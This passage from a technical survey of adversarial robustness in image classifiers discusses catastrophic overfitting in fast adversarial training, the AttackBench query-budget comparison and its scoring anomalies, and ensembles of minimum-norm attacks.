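On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the largest permitted step almost throughout, so adapting the step size hardly mattered. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, where SORA kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and N-FGSM kept only 1.90%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 18.56% and 15.52%. Teymourian and colleagues used the same SORA settings on every dataset. For the other methods, they used the best published settings, and a further search found no settings that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

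The SORA paper attributes the method's success partly to the variety of its perturbations, but its tests more strongly support the role of the adaptive step size. On PathMNIST, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45.56% to 17.23% without the computed step size, but only to 45.35% without the random sampling.

### Why the network does not recover

Pan's study concerns the weights rather than the attack. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights alongside the current ones. Pan took pairs of averaged and current weights from around the collapse and tested networks at intermediate points between them. For pairs from after the collapse, accuracy under ten PGD steps fell by 69% to 77% of its level along the way, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its own level. The training loss therefore gives the weights almost no reason to return. (The protocol uses softened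 labels, which keep the loss well above zero even for perfect predictions, so the percentage may understate the change.)

This completes the best current account of the collapse. FGSM training works while the loss is nearly linear within the budget. Once the weights drift to a region where the loss is no longer nearly linear, the FGSM examples become almost harmless, and the network is in effect training on clean images. This would explain why clean accuracy rises and why continued training does not restore robustness. It is still unclear what starts the drift. Pan suggests that the cause is random noise in the updates for some methods, but a persistent push in plain FGSM training.

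The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy throughout the collapse that Pan recorded. Part of this is delay, because the average covers roughly the last 2,000 batches, or about five epochs. In 4 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark, the averaged weights also collapsed, 6 to 24 epochs later. In the other 7, they did not collapse before training ended.

To counter collapse, Pan resets the current weights to their average whenever accuracy on held-out images under a ten-step PGD attack falls more than 8 points below its best value. The underlying training method combines a nuclear-norm penalty with a penalty on the distance between clean and perturbed logits. Two of its four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. With the reset, the method also reached the highest AutoAttack accuracy of any fast method in the comparison on all three datasets.

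The evidence for the reset is weaker than these results suggest. The reset was needed in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and in none of the reported runs on the other datasets, where the gains must come from the penalties. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset also failed to rescue plain FGSM training, which ended at 38.34%, about what the benchmark had reached by choosing a good checkpoint.

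### Watching for a collapse during training

A training program that reports only FGSM accuracy can show an improvement when robustness collapses. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, FGSM accuracy doubled as true robustness vanished. Clean accuracy doesn't reliably reveal the collapse either, since it rose during the one Pan recorded.

Wong and colleagues recommend attacking one training batch with five PGD steps at the end of each epoch and stopping if accuracy suddenly drops. With this early stopping, plain FGSM training reached 38.86% robust accuracy, although clean accuracy was only 71.14%. A much weaker attack can miss the collapse. In Pan's run, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during the collapse, whereas a ten-step attack revealed it.

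Gradients can give an earlier warning. Teymourian and colleagues track the cosine similarity between g and g′, which training computes anyway. In their FGSM run, the similarity began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged. Pan saw the similarity between FGSM and PGD directions decline for 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Both warnings come within a single epoch, so a check made only between epochs can miss them. The timing of the reset also matters. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, and the final network had 7.94% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of 50.61%.

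Even an iterated attack can fail to reveal a collapse. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, models trained on CIFAR-10 with the regulariser ELLE averaged 47.19% accuracy under 50 PGD steps but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give this average and spread. One of Pan's collapsed runs kept 59.2% accuracy under ten PGD steps on held-out images until the end of training, but on the test images it scored 25.62% under 50 PGD steps and 7.57% under AutoAttack.

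## Attacks compared under equal query budgets, 2024 to 2026

Published comparisons rarely give every attack the same amount of computation. The longest Carlini–Wagner runs took about 400,000 queries per image, while FGSM takes two. To remove this difference, Cinà and colleagues set a limit of 2,000 queries per image in AttackBench, where they tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Their results include the trust-region attack and FGSM on the same five CIFAR-10 networks, four of which were defended.

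### The rules of AttackBench

AttackBench places the network inside a program that counts forward and backward passes. The limit allows 1,000 steps for an attack that makes one of each per step. Once an attack reaches the limit, the program returns only correct labels and zero gradients, so the attack can finish its run but makes no further progress. The program also keeps the smallest successful perturbation from the run, even if the attack returns a worse one. Cinà and colleagues used each implementation's default settings, except that they shortened the Carlini–Wagner attack to fit the limit.

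They attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on five networks:

- C1, an undefended wide residual network;
- C2, a network with a proof of robustness;
- C3, an adversarially trained network meant to resist kinds of attack not used in its training;
- C4, the k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer;
- C5, a network from 2023, adversarially trained with additional synthetic images.

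They also attacked 5,000 images on four ImageNet networks.

Fixed-budget attacks don't minimise the size of the perturbation, so Cinà and colleagues ran each one at several perturbation budgets, ε, to find the smallest that worked. Their search doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success until it has one value that fails and one that succeeds, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between them. The trials share the 2,000 queries, so PGD gets about 100 steps at each of ten values of ε.

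With this search, the benchmark tests FGSM at several step lengths instead of one. FGSM always computes its gradient at the clean image, so changing ε changes the length of the step but not its direction. The recorded 40 forward and 20 backward passes are consistent with 20 trial budgets, with the same gradient recomputed for each. On the curved margin from the first section, m(δ) = 1 − 6δ + 6δ², a single FGSM step with a budget of 1 goes past all the errors. The search starts at 1/255 for the ℓ∞ norm and finds an error on the seventh trial, at 64/255 ≈ 0.251. The remaining trials approach 0.211, the smallest perturbation that works, whereas the trust-region attack stopped at 0.25.

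AttackBench thus largely removes the problem of overshooting and tests how good FGSM's direction is. Overshooting can still occur for the ℓ2 norm, because the search starts at 1, where the curved margin gives the correct label, and would then try only longer steps.

### The optimality score

To score the attacks, Cinà and colleagues first combine them all, taking for each image the smallest perturbation that any attack found. Let ε₀ be the size at which this combined attack has broken every image. Let A* be the area under its curve of robust accuracy against ε, from 0 to ε₀, and let A be the same area for the attack being scored. If the network's clean accuracy is ρ, the optimality score is

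(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

An attack that never succeeds leaves the accuracy at ρ up to ε₀, so A = ρε₀ and the score is 0. An attack that matches the smallest known perturbation on every image scores 1, or 100%.

If the network labels every clean image correctly, A is the average perturbation size, counting failures and any size above ε₀ as ε₀. Suppose the smallest known perturbations for four images are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and an attack finds 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for the first three but fails on the fourth. Then ε₀ = 0.4, A* = 0.25 and A = 0.275, which gives a score of 0.125/0.15, or 83%.

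An attack can score highly even if its perturbations are much larger than necessary, because the hardest image determines ε₀. Suppose 99 images need a perturbation of 0.1 and one needs 1. An attack whose perturbations were all twice as large as necessary would still score 89%.

### Scores for attacks that found nothing

Some of the published scores contradict the formula. The version of APGD in TorchAttacks, an attack library, made one forward pass per image on C1 and no backward pass. Its success rate was 5.2%, evidently the share of images that C1 mislabels without any attack. The formula should give a score of 0, but the reported scores are 66.2% in the ℓ2 norm and 66% in the ℓ∞ norm. This version also did nothing on the other four networks, yet scored between 56% and 71%.

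Cinà and colleagues do not explain how they count an image in the curve when an attack fails on it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the benchmark, defines a success as a misclassification within ε, so a failure should count as robust at every ε. The software may instead draw a straight line from the last success down to zero accuracy at ε₀. For an attack that never succeeds, this would make A equal to ρε₀/2 and the score at least 50%, which fits all ten results for the TorchAttacks version.

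The boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues shows a similar anomaly on C5 in the ℓ∞ norm. One implementation succeeded on 7.6% of images, the same as with no attack, and scored 63.2%. Another succeeded on 10.9% but scored only 19.3%. A few successes with very large perturbations would keep the curve high for longer before the line starts to fall, so the straight-line explanation fits here too.

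The score is therefore reliable only for attacks that succeed on nearly every image. For the others, the success rate is more informative. Cinà and colleagues measure it without limiting the perturbation size, so a working attack should reach 100%.

### The trust-region attack and FGSM

The tables in AttackBench list two unnamed configurations of the trust-region attack. They probably correspond to the fixed and the adaptive radius that Yao and colleagues tested, since one usually takes more steps and gets higher scores. The next table labels them "slow" and "fast". Each entry gives the success rate and then the optimality score, both in per cent. "Best" is the attack with the highest optimality score on that network. In the ℓ2 rows, FGSM's step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign.

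| Norm and network | FGSM | Trust region, slow | Trust region, fast | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, C1 (undefended) | 98.6 / 45.5 | 99.6 / 89.1 | 100 / 87.6 | 100 / 98.9 |
| ℓ2, C2 (provable) | 98.2 / 45.6 | 77.9 / 70.2 | 77.7 / 50.0 | 100 / 88.7 |
| ℓ2, C3 (adversarial training) | 100 / 25.6 | 100 / 79.6 | 100 / 74.0 | 100 / 98.0 |
| ℓ2, C4 (k-winners-take-all) | 99.1 / 38.6 | 58.8 / 73.4 | 55.0 / 44.8 | 100 / 95.8 |
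| ℓ2, C5 (adversarial training) | 92.3 / 36.0 | 37.5 / 74.7 | 38.6 / 59.1 | 100 / 98.4 |
| ℓ∞, C1 | 99.8 / 56.2 | 100 / 84.9 | 100 / 83.8 | 100 / 99.5 |
| ℓ∞, C2 | 99.0 / 84.1 | 99.6 / 88.1 | 98.7 / 86.6 | 100 / 97.8 |
| ℓ∞, C3 | 100 / 62.1 | 100 / 77.6 | 100 / 77.5 | 100 / 99.0 |
| ℓ∞, C4 | 97.4 / 51.8 | 99.3 / 64.2 | 97.0 / 62.2 | 100 / 95.8 |
| ℓ∞, C5 | 91.7 / 60.3 | 100 / 92.1 | 100 / 91.4 | 100 / 99.8 |

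On the undefended network, the trust-region attack found much smaller perturbations than FGSM for about the same amount of computation. In the ℓ2 norm, its fast configuration used 27 backward passes and scored 87.6%, while FGSM used 20 and scored 45.5%. In the ℓ∞ norm, it used only 13 or 14 backward passes, about ten of them to choose the rival class, so three or four gradient steps raised the score from FGSM's 56% to about 84%. Most of this gain must come from a better direction, because the benchmark had already searched for FGSM's best step length. The trust-region attack gets a new gradient after each step and follows the logits of one rival class instead of the cross-entropy loss, but these results do not separate the effects of those two differences.

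The trust-region attack also beat FGSM on all four defended networks in the ℓ∞ norm. Averaged over the five networks, FGSM scored 62.9%, the two trust-region configurations 80% and 81%, and the targeted form of APGD 97.6%. FGSM came closest on C2, four points behind the slow configuration. Training for provable robustness may keep such a network's loss nearly linear over short distances, which would suit a one-step attack.

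The ℓ2 results on C2, C4 and C5 are different. On C5, the trust-region attack failed on more than 60% of the images even without a size limit, while FGSM with its search succeeded on 92.3% and APGD on all of them. The slow configuration's score of 74.7% is not evidence against this, because the TorchAttacks version of APGD scored 70.9% there without doing anything.

The trust-region attack probably ran out of queries on C5. Its slow configuration, in the faster of two implementations, used about 1,600 queries per image on C5, compared with about 400 on C1. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary further from the image, so default steps that suit an undefended network may be too short to reach it before the queries run out. A larger starting radius might fix this, but Cinà and colleagues tested only default settings. An evaluator who had used this attack alone would have concluded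 that C5's accuracy does not fall below 62.5% at any ε.

Even where it always succeeds, the trust-region attack scores 8 to 24 points below the best attack. It stops as soon as the model misclassifies the input, while most of the leading attacks keep shrinking the perturbation. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks use only the gradient's direction and reduce their step size as they run. Fewer of them use Adam or momentum.

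The Carlini–Wagner attack still worked surprisingly well on some networks with so few queries, but poorly on others. Three of its ℓ2 implementations scored between 94% and 96% on C1 and C5, but between 44% and 79% on C2 and C4.

### An iterated attack that does worse than FGSM

DeepFool and FAB succeeded on most images against C4, the k-winners-take-all network, but needed enormous perturbations. The table gives success rates and optimality scores, in per cent, for some of the attacks, all from the AdvLib or Foolbox libraries.

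| Attack | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 100 / 95.8 | 100 / 95.8 |
| PGD | 99.3 / 70.1 | 100 / 81.9 |
| FGSM | 99.1 / 38.6 | 97.4 / 51.8 |
| FAB | 98.2 / 1.2 | 99.9 / 0.6 |
| DeepFool | 100 / 0.9 | 91.8 / 0.9 |

A possible reason is that the gradient reflects the slope of the small plateaus in this network's loss but not the jumps between them. DeepFool and FAB use the gradient's length to estimate the distance to the boundary. Suppose the margin is 1 and the plateau has a slope of −0.1, but the jumps make the margin fall by 5 per unit of distance on average. The linear approximation puts the boundary at a distance of 10 instead of about 0.2, so the first step is 50 times too long. FGSM uses only the gradient's direction, and the search over ε finds a suitable length.

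FGSM, a one-step attack, does better than the iterated attack DeepFool on this network, which is one of the warning signs of gradient masking. PGD and APGD, which are also iterated, both beat FGSM, so an evaluator who compared FGSM only with them would not see this sign.

APGD's score of 95.8% on C4 compares it with the best of the attacks in the benchmark, all of which use gradients. If these attacks all missed the same perturbations, the score would not show it, so APGD may not have come close to the true minimum. In 2020, Croce and Hein found that Square, which uses no gradients, lowered the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network much further than APGD did.

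### Implementations of the same attack

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more in score than two different attacks. On C5 in the ℓ2 norm, four implementations of PGD each succeeded on at least 99.9% of images, but their scores were 29.4%, 86.4%, 93.3% and 94.9%. The lowest is below FGSM's 36.0%, so an evaluator could replace a one-step test with a thousand-step one and get a worse estimate of robustness.

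Cinà and colleagues traced some of the differences to particular lines of code or default settings:

- The version of APGD in ART, another library, scored 25.6% on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. The original code scored 90.9%. ART starts the attack five times at each budget instead of once, so it ran out of queries before it could try smaller budgets.
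- On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2% in the ℓ2 norm and 39.1% in the ℓ∞ norm, compared with 95.9% and 97% for AdvLib's version. The original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used DLR, which does not depend on the scale of the logits.
- Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately instead of the gradient of their difference, which takes two backward passes per step instead of one.

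The first of these differences comes partly from the benchmark's rules. Restarts usually make an attack stronger, and ART's version might have done well with a larger query limit. The choice of loss matters more, because extra queries would not necessarily make up for a loss whose gradient vanishes.

The TorchAttacks version of APGD had no effect in the main experiments, where it processed images in batches of 128. When Cinà and colleagues gave it one image at a time, it succeeded on every image and scored 98.5%, which placed it among the best ℓ∞ attacks. The fault therefore seems to lie in how the code handles batches. Running the attack on an undefended network would have exposed the fault immediately, because accuracy would have stayed at almost 95%.

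The boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues ranked last in the ℓ∞ norm, although it had matched or beaten its competitors in almost every test in 2019. It needs a misclassified image to start from. On C1 in the ℓ2 norm, Foolbox's version made 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it apparently spent its whole run looking for a starting image and never stepped along the boundary. Its success rate there was 5.4%, barely above the share of images C1 already mislabels. The original code crashes if any image in the batch lacks a misclassified starting point.

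Foolbox's version found more starting points on C3, where it succeeded on 92.0% of images in the ℓ∞ norm and scored 90.7%. In 2019, Brendel and colleagues avoided the problem of missing starting points by starting from other images in the dataset. The attack therefore ranks low more because of how it starts by default than because of how it searches along the boundary.

### The cost of a whole curve

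Mura and colleagues measured how much time a minimum-norm attack saves by producing the whole robustness curve in one run. Their tuned attack, HO-FMN, found its best perturbations in about 5 seconds. APGD has to run again for each ε. Its binary search needed about 20 seconds and stopped improving at the fourth of its five budgets.

These times exclude tuning. For each combination of loss, optimiser and step-size schedule, Mura and colleagues ran 32 trial attacks of 200 steps on 128 images. Tuning one combination took about 263 seconds on average, more than ten times as long as APGD's search. Tuning may still be worthwhile for a network that many people will test. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, the tuned attack reduced accuracy further than the better of two APGD versions on seven of nine CIFAR-10 networks and all three ImageNet networks. Mura and colleagues gave APGD no restarts, so the result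 does not show that one tuned attack can replace all of AutoAttack.

### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

No attack reached an average score of 100% in AttackBench, so a combination should do better than any single attack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, Scionis and colleagues built combinations for total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They started with seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN, ALMA and a new version of APGD that adjusts ε during a single run. They then added runs from random starting points and runs aimed at particular wrong classes.

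A greedy algorithm decides how to spend the queries. It starts with an empty ensemble and considers every way to add an attack or run an existing one for longer. It then makes the change with the largest value of

(increase in the average optimality score) / (additional queries),

and repeats until the budget runs out. Since the algorithm never removes anything, the ensemble for 4,000 queries is part of the one for 8,000, and an evaluator can continue an earlier test instead of starting again.

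The best single attacks do not necessarily make the best ensemble. DDN was at the top of AttackBench's ℓ2 ranking, but none of the three ℓ2 ensembles contains it. They combine ALMA, APGD and PDGD, a primal-dual method. Presumably DDN succeeds on so many of the same inputs as these attacks that its queries were better used on other runs.

Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each. The average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, so the ensembles were not merely fitted to the first group. The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 test networks. The first two columns of results count the networks on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack. The last column gives the mean difference in robust accuracy at the standard budget, where a negative number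 means the ensemble was stronger.

| Norm | Optimality score | Robust accuracy at the standard ε | Mean difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 |

The ensembles improved on AutoAttack most clearly in the ℓ2 tests. Even the 4,000-query ensemble lowered robust accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did on all 13 networks. The largest gap was on an ImageNet network with a perturbation budget of 3, where AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy and the 12,000-query ensemble left 15.5%, so AutoAttack had overestimated robust accuracy by almost five points.

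In the ℓ∞ norm, which most published defences use, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the standard budget. It also used fewer queries, averaging at most about 6,700 per image on any test network, because it stops attacking an image once it finds an error.

AutoAttack does worse on the optimality scores than in the direct comparison, which may be partly due to how its curve was estimated. AutoAttack gives no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve is convex, these lines lie above it, which enlarges the area under the curve and lowers AutoAttack's score. This does not affect the accuracies at the standard budget.

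### Rankings that change with the budget

Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the defences at different values of ε. In the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as ε varied. In the ℓ∞ norm, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places.

In one example, a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations kept 70.3% accuracy under the largest ensemble at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together kept 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second network was more robust. In the ℓ∞ norm, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks that reversed beyond the standard budget. The standard ℓ∞ ranking is therefore a better guide to larger budgets than the number of changed places suggests.

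One method ranks defences without choosing an ε by comparing each network with an imaginary best defence. For each image, this defence is assigned the largest distance that the attack ensemble needed on any of the networks. A network's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under that defence's curve. The norm must still be chosen, and it affects the ranking. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first in the ℓ∞ norm, with 87.7%, ranked fourteenth in the ℓ1 norm, with 25.5%. The score also gives weight to values of ε that may not matter for a particular use, so two networks with the same score can behave very differently at small ε.

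Scionis and colleagues suggest using these curves to save queries. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000, an evaluator can reject the new defence early, because further queries cannot raise its curve. The new defence would do worse under the full ensemble, but this does not prove that it is less robust. Both curves are only upper bounds on robustness, and an attack outside the ensemble might lower the older defence's curve more.

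### Attacks outside the benchmarks

All the attacks in the ensembles are white-box and gradient-based. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks cannot faithfully evaluate defences with misleading gradients or non-differentiable parts. AutoAttack partly avoids this problem because it includes Square, which does not use gradients. An ensemble could score almost 100% on a network with masked gradients if all the attacks in the pool failed in the same way, because the score is not checked against an independent estimate of the true minimum. Scionis and colleagues note that others could add black-box attacks to the pool, although these would need a different measure of computational effort.

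*TransferBench* (Brau, 2025) tested black-box attacks that make adversarial examples on several substitute networks and then refine them using the target network's outputs. The tests covered 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The existing methods did not generalise to harder settings, such as robust targets, and the refinement brought little or no benefit, contrary to earlier claims. An evaluator who suspects gradient masking therefore cannot assume that a transferred attack will find the perturbations that a gradient attack has missed.
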